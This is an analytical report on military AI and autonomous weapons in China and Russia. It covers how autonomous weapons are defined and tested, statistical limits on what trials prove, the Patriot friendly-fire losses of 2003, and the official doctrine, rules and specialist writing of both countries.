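# Military AI and autonomy in China and Russia: what is known, how it is tested, and whether rivalry erodes safety

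## Testing an autonomous weapon, and what outsiders can see of it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Navies have had a few since the 1980s, chiefly guns that shoot at incoming missiles faster than a crew could react. Armed forces, including those of China and Russia, are now putting machine learning, in which a program learns from examples, into drones, missiles and the software that headquarters use to find targets. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party, calls modernizing with artificial intelligence and related technologies "intelligentization". Russia is trying out new software in Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies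 (CSIS) in Washington.

Neither China nor Russia publishes much about how it tests autonomous weapons. Outsiders rely on doctrine, journal articles, procurement tenders, parade footage and wreckage, and they disagree about what this evidence shows. Judging it requires some understanding of what testing such a weapon involves and how little even a well-run test can prove.

### Who selects the target

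Military writers sort weapons by a person's role in "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has chosen. With a human on the loop, the weapon picks and attacks targets by itself while someone watches and can call it off. With the human out of the loop, nobody is supervising, or nobody could step in in time.

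The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines official terms that roughly match these. A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An "autonomous" weapon selects its own targets, and it is "operator-supervised" if a person can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The difficulty is in deciding what counts as selecting a target. Under the directive, an officer who points to a particular column of tanks has selected a target, but one who orders a drone to attack any tank of a certain model within ten kilometers has not, because a type of target is too general to count. That drone is therefore autonomous. A missile that locks on after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches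 on. The same missile with the same software can therefore be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how a crew uses it, and no one can tell from the wreckage which procedures the crew followed.

News reports use "AI weapon" for at least three different things. The first is terminal guidance, onboard software that steers a weapon in the last part of its flight, usually to a target a person has chosen. For example, a pilot marks a truck on the screen, jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone flies the last few hundred meters on its own. The second is autonomous target selection, in which software chooses the target. The third is a decision support system, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, which was built for intelligence and targeting. This kind of system sorts information or proposes options to a commander, who formally decides, and the system itself does not attack.

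Terminal guidance, target selection and decision support fail in different ways. When terminal guidance fails, the weapon tends to hit something next to the target. When target selection fails, the weapon can hit something no person had ever looked at, such as a bus. When decision support fails, it produces a plausible recommendation that a hurried officer approves, so testing the software without the officer doesn't show whether the officer would catch the error.

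CSIS argues that the line between a weapon and the software directing it is breaking down. It proposes that the definition of an autonomous weapon cover software that assigns targets and tells drones when to strike, because such software would be selecting and engaging targets in the directive's sense. The 2023 text excludes systems that are not weapon systems. How far to accept the proposal depends on how closely officers review the software's output. The software is an adviser if they examine each proposal, but that distinction becomes mostly formal when they approve hundreds an hour.

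Even specialists use "autonomous" loosely. The CSIS paper says both that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia closest, and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements can be true only if they use the word in different senses. International forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon either, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely conflate the official categories, which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons. A claim that China or Russia "has" autonomous weapons is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether a person or the weapon chose the target.

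### The four parts of testing

Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the work of finding out whether a system meets its specification and does what its users need. An imaginary loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target, can show how the four parts differ. Its software is supposed to recognize tanks and attack them without a pilot's approval, but only inside a boundary drawn on a map.

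In testing, engineers might fly a drone forty times over a range with tanks, trucks and a tractor on it, and log what it attacked and what it ignored. Evaluation is deciding what those results mean. Thirty-six correct flights out of forty may or may not be good enough, and it matters a great deal whether the four failures happened in varied conditions or all in fog.

Verification tests whether the drone meets its written specification, which might require it to recognize a tank from 800 meters in daylight and never to attack outside the boundary. Validation tests whether a drone built to that specification is useful to the people who will fly it. If the enemy's tanks sit under netting with welded cages on top, and the specification doesn't mention netting, the drone can meet every requirement and still be no use to the brigade that depends on it.

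Who runs the trials matters too. In developmental testing, engineers test their own design. In operational testing, ordinary users with two weeks' training and little sleep operate the drone in conditions close to combat, including jamming and mud.

A 2024 Pentagon manual on testing AI-enabled systems, quoted in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), requires the government to keep its test data independent of the contractor's training data. Otherwise, a program trained on the test images could score well by memorizing them, and its score would not predict how well it recognizes a tank it has never seen.

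The results go into what American testers call an assurance case, a structured argument based on test evidence that a system is trustworthy enough to field in stated conditions. Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, points out that each American service sets its own standards for this evidence, including sample sizes and the kinds of enemy deception a system must withstand. One service's testers don't have to accept, or even read, another's case for much the same software.

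### Why learned software is hard to test

Engineers can read the rules they wrote for older guidance software. Nobody can tell by inspecting a trained image recognizer how it will respond to a new picture, so testers have to try it on a sample of pictures, and there are too many possible variations to cover. Light, weather, viewing angle, camouflage, background and battle damage all change how a tank looks. Ten such factors with five settings each make nearly ten million combinations.

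The battlefield will also differ from the training data in ways that no one listed in advance. If the developer photographed tanks only on a proving ground in summer, the drone has not been trained on snow, burned-out hulls or farm machinery. Its accuracy on the proving ground is weak evidence of how it will perform when it encounters them.

An enemy will try to fool an autonomous weapon with decoys, paint, jamming and false navigation signals, and will change tricks once one stops working. Directive 3000.09 therefore requires weapons to perform "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". That is the right standard, but testers can only stage the countermeasures they have thought of.

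Software updates can invalidate earlier test results. If an enemy's inflatable tanks fool a drone and the developer retrains the software to ignore them, the retraining may also change how the drone treats real tanks or tractors. For changes made after initial operational testing, the directive requires new checks that critical safety features have not degraded. A change in how the system moves from one operating state to another (from searching to attacking, for example) may mean repeating operational tests on the whole system. But the directive also calls for proof that crews can have the algorithms reprogrammed quickly on new data, and retesting slows this down. The directive partly addresses the conflict by calling for automated testing and simulation wherever feasible, which is quick but requires testing the simulator as well.

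Swarms add another testing problem because drones that share what they see can do things that none of them does alone. If one drone in a swarm of twenty misidentifies a greenhouse as a tank and passes the report on, the other nineteen may treat it as confirmed. Testing each drone separately, however thoroughly, will not reveal this. The directive sensibly asks for analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", but it is hard to write a test plan for behavior that no one has anticipated.

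### What 300 clean trials prove

There is a simple sum that puts a limit on what any test record can show. Call it a failure when the drone attacks something that is not a tank, and suppose it flies *n* trials without one. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

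(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

A run of 300 trials without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 percent. A drone that fails on average once in 200 flights would still have a 22 percent chance of completing all 300 without a failure. One failure in the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free trials, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

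CSIS reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Most have human pilots today, but if 100,000 of them chose their own targets, even a 1 percent failure rate would mean a thousand attacks on the wrong target.

The bound also holds only for the conditions tested. If the 300 flights are split evenly over ten kinds of terrain and weather, each kind gets 30 flights, and the bound for any one of them is about 10 percent. The trials have to be independent as well. Three hundred passes over the same field, past the same three hulls, are closer to a handful of trials repeated many times. A manufacturer's announced success rate therefore means little without the number of trials, what varied between them, and what counted as a failure.

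### The American yardstick

Most Western writing measures China and Russia against the United States, largely because so much of the American system is written down and public. The standard is Directive 3000.09, an independent office for operational testing, and published test reports. China and Russia also have military test rules.

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though people often think it does. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the quoted phrase has lacked a clear definition. Most autonomous weapons must pass two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. In the first, officials check, among other things, that test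 plans exist, and in the second they check that the tests assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews. So are operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, as long as they target equipment and not people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. Weapons that are exempt or receive a waiver must still meet the directive's testing rules.

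Congress set up the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's managers would judge its trials. The office approves operational test plans for major programs and publishes an annual report, from which outsiders learn that a missile or aircraft performed badly. It may never look closely at a cheap drone outside the major programs. The administration's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

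The rules are also under revision. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year thereafter. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to ask what safeguards would apply if the revision compressed TEVV. The Senate Armed Services Committee also approved a draft bill that would write the existing review process into law and set up a repository of failures and near misses. The update was due in early September, so the 2023 provisions are a baseline, and a later text may differ from them.

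The American system is also less open than its published rules suggest. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions to the Pentagon about whether any autonomous weapon had won approval. Officials talked about their intent to operate in a trustworthy manner but declined to discuss any specific weapon. An outsider can read the American rules in full and still not know how a particular drone fared under them. Anyone who studies the PLA faces a larger gap of the same kind.

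### Patriot, 2003

Good rules and a long test history do not guarantee a safe weapon either. Patriot, the US Army's air-defense missile system, had been in service for about two decades and had been used in one war when the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. On March 23, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

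Britain's Ministry of Defence investigated the Tornado's loss and found that the battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were broad, covering missiles from around the world and not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery's crew had very little time to decide. The system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

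The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's system for telling friend from foe had performed poorly in the war. Training exercises before the war had revealed the same fault, but no one had fixed it. The board also found that the army had built its procedures around heavy missile attack, with largely automatic operation and crews trained to trust the software. But Iraq fired few missiles, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which gave Patriot millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Two fatal errors in millions of chances is a failure rate far too low for a few hundred trials to have detected.

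Patriot used rules that engineers had written and could inspect, with no machine learning, and people were supervising it. It is also the sort of defensive system that Directive 3000.09 now exempts from senior review. The public learned an unusual amount afterwards because two governments investigated and published at least summaries of their findings.

### Three claims to keep apart

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, judged that existing American procedures could ensure safe and reliable autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* also found "little evidence" that competitors had equally rigorous procedures. This could mean that China and Russia lack such procedures or that they keep them secret, and a good deal of later writing does not distinguish between the two.

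Much of the argument about Chinese and Russian military AI runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- **China and Russia test these weapons poorly.** This is a claim about what happens at their test ranges. Evidence for it would be skipped trials, complaints from their own engineers, or failures in combat that a competent test would have caught.
- **Outsiders cannot tell how well China and Russia test.** This is a claim about the observers. It can be true of an army whose secret testing is excellent.
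- **Rivalry makes states test less than they otherwise would.** This is a claim about causes, and it covers the United States as much as its rivals. Supporting it takes a comparison, for instance of one country's testing before and after the pressure rose. The commission reasoned along these lines about nuclear command, which it described as a prisoner's dilemma: governments that trust their rivals not to build risky systems have less reason to build their own.

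Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, an army might skip its winter trials because someone in the procurement office stole the money, even if rivalry with another country played no part.

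## Official doctrine, rules and statements in China and Russia

Official documents are the easiest evidence on Chinese and Russian military AI to obtain, and both governments have produced many. They show what each government has publicly committed to, which has some value because an officer who ignores a signed regulation takes a risk, and a diplomat who contradicts last year's paper has to explain why. But outsiders would need trial reports to know what happens at a test range, and neither country routinely publishes them.

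### Faster weapons and better tests

The PLA describes its modernization as a move from "informationized" warfare, built on networks and data, to "intelligentized" warfare. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI dependence and political blind spots* (2025), the PLA expects decision support systems to play a central role, processing battlefield data in real time so that commanders can decide quickly. The report also says that China has turned to AI, wargaming platforms and predictive models as a substitute for combat experience. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, which makes its simulators hard to check. Simulated battles are usually compared with real ones, and the PLA would have to use other countries' battles.

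On July 30, 2026, Xi Jinping, who heads both the Communist Party and the armed forces, set out the priorities for the next few years at a Politburo study session. Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) reports that he called for "enhancing military application of unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually building an "intelligent military system". In the same passage, he asked for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation".

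The Chinese wording is weaker than the English. Xinhua's Chinese-language report (2026) uses the phrase 搞好实战化检验评估, roughly "do a good job of checking and assessing under combat-like conditions", which has no word for "rigorous". The term 检验评估 is also general and can cover inspections of troops, whereas the PLA's rules on testing weapons use 试验鉴定, "test and appraisal". Xi may have meant weapon trials, the readiness of whole units, or both, so the English version is weak evidence of what he meant.

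Xi also asked for better supervision of major military projects, as part of the campaign against corruption. That suggests the leadership is not satisfied with current supervision, though he did not mention AI projects specifically.

The PLA's own newspaper has been praising speed. The Institute for the Study of War's *China Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026* (2026) describes a PLA Daily article of August 19 on how data from the Ukrainian front rapidly changes the design of unmanned systems. Another article that week called cheap unmanned systems the "spear" of modern conflict. Rapid redesign leaves less time for thorough retesting, a conflict that also arises under the American directive. In his reported remarks, Xi endorses both new technology and careful assessment, but doesn't say which should take priority when there isn't time for both.

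### The PLA's testing rules

The PLA's basic rules on testing weapons took effect on February 10, 2022. Grevatt (2022), writing for the defense publisher Janes, gives their English title as "Regulations on the Test and Appraisal of Military Equipment". Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment assessment* (2022) reported that the regulations have 56 articles in 11 chapters and cover the "basic tasks, contents and management mechanisms" of testing. The announcement doesn't reproduce the articles or list the stages a weapon has to pass.

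Zhou Chenming, a Beijing analyst, told the South China Morning Post that the rules mainly aimed to give the PLA the final decision because it is the consumer of the weapons, as Chan reported in *China's military 'gets final say on weapons' with new combat-readiness rules*. Zhou said the PLA would take the initiative in testing and could even join in developing a weapon. This explanation implies that manufacturers had more influence before 2022, which would have been a real weakness. But it leaves open whether the PLA's testers are independent of the officers who ordered the weapon, which matters because an officer who has spent years helping to design a drone may be reluctant to fail it.

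Operational testing exists as a category in the PLA. In *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare*, Zhong, Zhang and Wu (2024) designed an operational test for an unnamed piece of equipment. All three work at a numbered PLA unit in Beijing.

Other rules cover the steps before and after testing. Revised regulations on equipment research, with 49 articles in eight chapters, took effect in March 2025. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025) lists quality control, cost management, acceptance and safety among their subjects, and describes a vision of high-quality, efficient and low-cost work. *Requirements for equipment inspection and acceptance* (2023), a published military standard from the Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department, replaced two standards from 2006. Acceptance inspection checks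 what a factory delivers, so it can catch a badly soldered board in a drone but would not reveal that the designers had never trained or tested its software on tanks under netting.

China therefore has written rules for developing, testing and accepting weapons, and has revised the rules for each stage since 2022. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence found "little evidence" of rigorous Chinese procedures in 2021, before any of these revisions, so citing that finding today without mentioning them would be incomplete. However, the public summaries do not answer the questions that matter most for machine-learning software: how many trials a drone needs, who can waive them, and whether retrained software must be tested again. For the United States, outsiders can check which of these questions Directive 3000.09 answers, if any.

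### The weapon China would ban

China's most detailed statements on autonomous weapons are papers for the UN. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) that weapons using AI "must be under human control" and that countries must try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. The paper also says that countries should improve the technology's reliability and their ability to assess it, train operators, and avoid prematurely using technologies that may have serious consequences.

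These demands are sensible, and the one about premature use is directly relevant to testing. But the ministry addressed them to "countries" in general. The paper describes no Chinese procedures, so outsiders can compare the PLA's conduct only with the broad promise itself.

The following year, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed to divide autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which a treaty should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which governments should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five basic characteristics:

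- it carries enough explosive or other means to kill;
- no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets";
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

The proposed ban covers weapons with all five features. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that China bought in the 1990s, is a useful test of the list. A crew launches the Harpy toward an area where they expect enemy air defenses. It then circles, searches for radar signals that match the types stored in its memory, and dives on the source without a person approving that particular radar as a target.

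The Harpy is lethal. It also seems to operate without human control, although China could reply that the crew exercised control by choosing the area and the kinds of radar. The original model is a fire-and-forget weapon, so the crew cannot call it off. But it attacks only radars, and it doesn't learn in flight. It therefore has at most three of the five characteristics, so the ban would not apply.

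Adding machine learning would not change this. A newer Harpy that taught itself to recognize unfamiliar radars might meet the fifth condition, but it would still not meet the fourth as long as it attacked only radars. Almost any weapon with a target filter, however poor, would fall outside the ban for the same reason. A weapon that China's proposal did cover, one that kills regardless of its target, would already be illegal because the laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks, and no competent army would want to buy it.

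A Lawfare analysis of an earlier version of the five characteristics warned that a ban based on them could be symbolic while implicitly legitimizing other weapons with considerable autonomy. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, West Point's center for the law of war, likewise calls the threshold "remarkably narrow" and points out that China is developing many of the capabilities left outside the ban. The working paper says the characteristics are "not limited to" these five, so China could add more, but because a weapon must meet all of them to be banned, each addition would narrow the ban further.

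The proposal's definition of acceptable weapons is stricter than critics tend to acknowledge. These weapons must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. The Harpy fails that test too, so it is neither unacceptable nor acceptable. The same is true of drones with terminal guidance, which are much more common, because their operators can't call off an attack once jamming has cut the radio link. If China took the condition literally, the PLA could not use terminal guidance as a defense against jamming, which is one of the main reasons to have it. A Chinese drone with this feature would be good evidence that the PLA interprets the condition loosely.

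The American directive draws the line differently and would class the Harpy as autonomous, because the crew has selected only a type of target. Neither approach measures how well a weapon works. In its paper, China calls for acceptable weapons to be "secure, credible, reliable and manageable", but leaves each country to decide on its own measures. As a party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, China must also review the legality of new weapons. According to the Lieber Institute, China discloses very little about those reviews, much like other major powers.

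### What the PLA's newspaper prints about command

Doctrine on decision support is easier to follow because the PLA writes about it often. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Jaehwan Lim of Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo searched the full text of about 57,000 PLA Daily articles on AI, command or Party control for combinations of Chinese keywords. The articles came from a collection of more than 145,000 published between January 2018 and June 2026. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a person, in phrases such as "the commander decides". Lim relied on keywords alone, without human coders or a trained classifier, so the counts measure how often certain wording appears and are little guide to the argument around it.

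The number of articles affirming the commander's final authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase that Lim stresses. Over the same period, articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share affirming the commander's authority rose only from 4.7 percent to 6.1 percent. At the 2018 share, there would have been about 117 such articles in 2025, so about two-thirds of the increase comes from the newspaper publishing more about AI. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, and as a share of that narrower group, articles affirming the commander's authority became only slightly more common.

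So the PLA doesn't insist on human command much more than it used to, relative to how much it writes about AI, but Lim's counts show that it never stopped insisting. The PLA Daily is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and Lim notes that it prints nothing without authorization. The message is therefore the institution's settled public position. As Lim says, this is evidence of commitment, not sincerity, and it can't show what individual officers believe. It also can't show how long a commander has to consider the software's proposal, which determines whether the commander really makes the final decision.

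Lim also found about 340 articles in the PLA's newspaper that connect AI with training data, its quality or its management. The annual number rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, with another 71 in the first half of 2026. Some warn that a model trained on skewed data may direct fire at secondary targets. Others describe a "high score, low ability" trap, in which a narrow training set produces a system that does well in evaluation and badly elsewhere. Western testers worry about the same problem.

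Complaints about fabricated data are also increasing. The newspaper used the phrase 数据造假, "data fabrication", 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from six in the whole of the previous year. Terms for false or concealed reporting appear in 50 to 70 articles a year. These numbers are small, and some of the articles concern civilian statistics. Complaints may also have increased without any increase in fabrication. At the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules that warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", and a newspaper under the same commission would probably take up the theme.

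Over eight and a half years, no article in the newspaper links the pressure on officers to report good news with the quality of the data that military AI would learn from, and this omission interests Lim most. Lim suggests that the PLA may not have seen the connection, or that nobody can print it because that would mean blaming Xi's purges, but says open sources cannot settle which is right. The second explanation seems more likely in a censored press, though engineers might still discuss the problem in private.

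Lim argues that every faked exercise result becomes training data, but gives no case in which this has happened. The argument applies mainly to decision support systems that draw on readiness reports and personnel records. Lim accepts that software trained on sensor data, such as an image recognizer in a drone, is much less exposed to this problem. But people also write the reports on drone trials, and officers who inflate their unit's readiness because they have watched their superiors disappear would have the same reason to inflate a drone's trial results.

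### Whether Party control makes China cautious

A common argument is that China will be slow to let machines control the use of force because the Party will not share control of the army. At the July 2026 session, Xi repeated that the gun must always obey the Party. Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that China forbids AI to lead the armed forces. Researchers at the PLA's National Defense University have built a "virtual commander" with supreme authority over simulated forces, but they confine it to a laboratory.

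Lim starts from the same distrust but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two top PLA leaders with substantial operational experience. Five of the six people Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are now gone. Lim argues that if Xi doesn't trust his officers, software that can replace some of their judgment becomes attractive. Lim takes the idea that AI might make up for a weak officer corps from Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who based it on thousands of Chinese procurement requests.

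The PLA Daily offers little direct support for either argument. Its articles reject the idea of replacing commanders with AI, but they rarely cite Party control as the reason. They give operational reasons, chiefly that only a person can bear responsibility for war, well over 20 times as often. Lim rightly warns against reading too much into this, since officers may find it safer to defend their own standing in professional language.

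Lim's argument also has a gap, because an army that trusts its officers completely could still want decision support systems that sort information faster than its staff can. The purchases alone are therefore not evidence of distrust. The two arguments are also partly about different systems. The Party could welcome software that gives Beijing a clearer view of its officers but refuse to field drones that pick their own targets beyond Beijing's control. Evidence on whether the software's output goes to the local commander or to someone higher up would help to decide between the two arguments, but official texts do not provide it.

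### Human control in Russian documents

In 2022, Russia's armed forces adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI, according to Russia's 2025 submission to the UN. The concept probably became public the following spring. *Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023) reported that the defense ministry had released its only official public document touching on military AI in March 2023, and that the document enshrined human control. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a Russian working paper for an expert meeting in Geneva that month.

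In later submissions, made in 2024 and 2025, Russia explained what it means by human control by listing eight ways to exercise it. A few are what most people would expect, such as limits on target types, time and area, and the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off. But the list also includes greater reliability, operator training, supervision of production and of disposal, and testing in a real operating environment.

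Russia treats testing as a form of human control. Testing does help a commander predict what a drone will do after launch, but Russia sets no minimum and doesn't say which of the eight forms of control a weapon needs. A drone that finds and attacks targets on its own inside a ten-kilometer box, with no radio link, could count as controlled because engineers had tested it and an inspector had visited the factory. Russia also says that a weapon's control system should allow intervention by a human operator "or the upper-level control system", so the supervisor might be another machine. In wartime, testing a weapon in a "real operating environment" could mean testing it at the front.

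Russia has also increasingly objected to terms used in testing. In 2024 it objected to the phrase "meaningful human control", and in 2025 it added "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" to the terms it considered inappropriate. In a June working paper, Russia (2026) again rejected reliability, explainability and traceability as subjective and non-legal. Yet the same paper lists increased reliability as a way to maintain human control and cites reliability among the advantages of AI. Most likely, Russia accepts reliability as a goal for its own engineers but rejects it as a standard that foreigners could apply. This doesn't mean that Russian engineers test badly, but it makes the quality of their testing harder for outsiders to assess.

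Russia's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon is even more convenient than China's. It covers a fully autonomous unmanned device "other than ordnance" that works without any operator involvement. On a plain reading, loitering munitions are ordnance, so the definition would exclude both the Harpy and Russia's own Lancet, however much autonomy they had. Russia told the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe in February 2025 that there were no working models of lethal autonomous weapons (Russia, 2025), which may well be true under this definition.

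Russia's official position on AI in command systems resembles China's. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds that under Russian doctrine, AI processes sensor data and offers forecasts and recommendations, while commanders keep formal authority. However, Bendett cites Russian experts who think their military intends to move from human to machine decisions, and an official of the state's Advanced Research Foundation who said in 2020 that robots would eventually replace human fighters.

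### Russian plans, trials and standards

Russia's official plans and statements point to wider military use of AI. In August 2024, Defense Minister Andrei Belousov called AI, robots and drones crucial to victory, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Defense Minister Says Robots, AI Key to Defeating West* (2024). That month officials also presented a ten-year defense plan with its own section on AI, according to Defense News' *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (2024). The Kremlin has since said that the state armaments program for 2027–2036 will make wide use of AI. TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* adds that the program will coordinate weapons development and purchases with work on test ranges. Including the ranges is a modest sign that the government takes trials seriously, but it doesn't show what weapons will have to do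 to pass them.

Russian weapons traditionally go through preliminary trials and then state trials before the armed forces accept them. The defense ministry has a research and testing center for robotics, and Bendett describes a laboratory at its ERA technology park that develops, trains and tests neural networks. Russia, like China, therefore has institutions for testing military AI, but it is not clear from official statements how they divide the work on a drone with learned software, or whether any of them can stop it from reaching the front.

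The ministry has written a dense set of military standards for automated command systems, but CSIS judges them partly obsolete, with gaps on cybersecurity, data and how systems work together. Developers often start without complete information on what users need, partly because the ministry still collects it with paper questionnaires. A test can only verify software against its specification, so a poor specification weakens every later trial. These findings concern command software and may not apply to drones.

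Civilian law is unlikely to fill the gaps. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) says that Russia's national AI strategy to 2030, updated in 2024, reinforces the principle of human accountability. But a draft AI law from March 2026 exempts defense and security, so it would not require weapons to be tested even if it took effect.

The war in Ukraine also shows that a promise of human control does not guarantee the protection of civilians. The Lieber Institute describes Russian drones controlled through a fiber-optic cable, which jamming cannot disrupt. The pilot can watch the target and abort until the last moment, as Russia's UN papers recommend. Russian pilots have used these drones to hunt civilians. The institute concludes that Russia's AI-enhanced weapons are more likely to weaken compliance with the laws of war than to strengthen it, but these attacks are poor evidence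 for that because people chose the targets.

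## What Chinese and Russian specialists write about their own testing problems

Officers, engineers and academics in China and Russia write about military AI in professional journals, mostly in their own languages, and some of them are blunter than their governments. Strategy papers are a poor guide to what happens in practice, and skeptics can dismiss them as "cheap talk", as a paper from CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out. Engineers writing for other engineers have less reason to posture, for example when they report that they have no standard data for testing a missile.

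### Chinese complaints, 2020 to 2022

The best baseline is *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), another CSET study. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found that 59 discussed obstacles to developing or fielding the technology. Affiliates of the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defense industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 listed no affiliation. Over three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defense industry or other government bodies.

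Some of these specialists point out that nobody can fully evaluate an autonomous weapon, because nobody can test it in every scenario. This is true in every country, and more money or discipline would not change it.

Others say that trials can be dangerous. A drone being tested on whether it picks the right target may attack the wrong one. They also complain about the cost. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and if each trial destroys a loitering munition, all 3,000 munitions are lost.

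The complaint about standards is more informative to outsiders, because a government could fix a missing standard. Authors ask for test standards for drone swarms, teams of people and machines, and brain-computer interfaces. Some want standard datasets for testing missiles that use AI. Without a shared dataset, two factories can each report that their seeker is 95 percent accurate, and the PLA can't compare the two seekers.

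Specialists also find it hard to measure how "intelligent" a system is, and say that soldiers will not trust a weapon whose intelligence nobody can verify. Part of the problem may be that they are asking the wrong question. Intelligence has no unit of measurement, unlike a missile's range, and a brigade mainly needs to know how often a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank.

Several authors want everyone involved, from device makers to network suppliers and end users, to test their own products rigorously before anyone links them together. Bresnick writes that testers have to try a drone alone and then as part of a swarm. These authors recognize that drones can pass errors to one another, a problem that some much simpler testing proposals do not address.

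Bresnick found more detail in the articles on how to set up or improve testing than on what was wrong with it, and attributes this to the subject being fairly new. Bresnick also treats recommendations as evidence of weakness, because openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career. For example, he takes a call for dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment as a sign that the author thinks the PLA needs to make progress there. This is a reasonable way to read a censored press, but academics everywhere end their papers with recommendations, and sometimes they recommend more of what already exists, so some of the gaps the study reports are inferences.

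The PLA's regulations on testing took effect in February 2022, more than two years into the three-year period the study covers. The PLA may since have adopted much of what these authors wanted, at least on paper.

### Scarce data and the wrong target

These specialists worry even more about data. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy explain that the military records some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it, so other units can't train software on it. Some scholars point out that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, and that a system trained on them may behave differently in a war. Others doubt that combat footage would solve the problem, because confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label. The person labeling a frame may never find out whether a burning object was a tank or a decoy.

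Bresnick treats the shortage of recordings mostly as a training problem, but it limits testing just as much. Both need the same recordings, and any that a developer uses for training can't be used in an independent test.

Many authors also fear that unreliable AI would cause unwanted escalation, attacks on civilians, and friendly fire in a war. Among their reasons are that current software cannot reliably tell combatants from non-combatants, and that warships and civilian ships are hard to distinguish with sensors in crowded waters. Several add that soldiers who don't trust a system will use it badly or leave it switched off.

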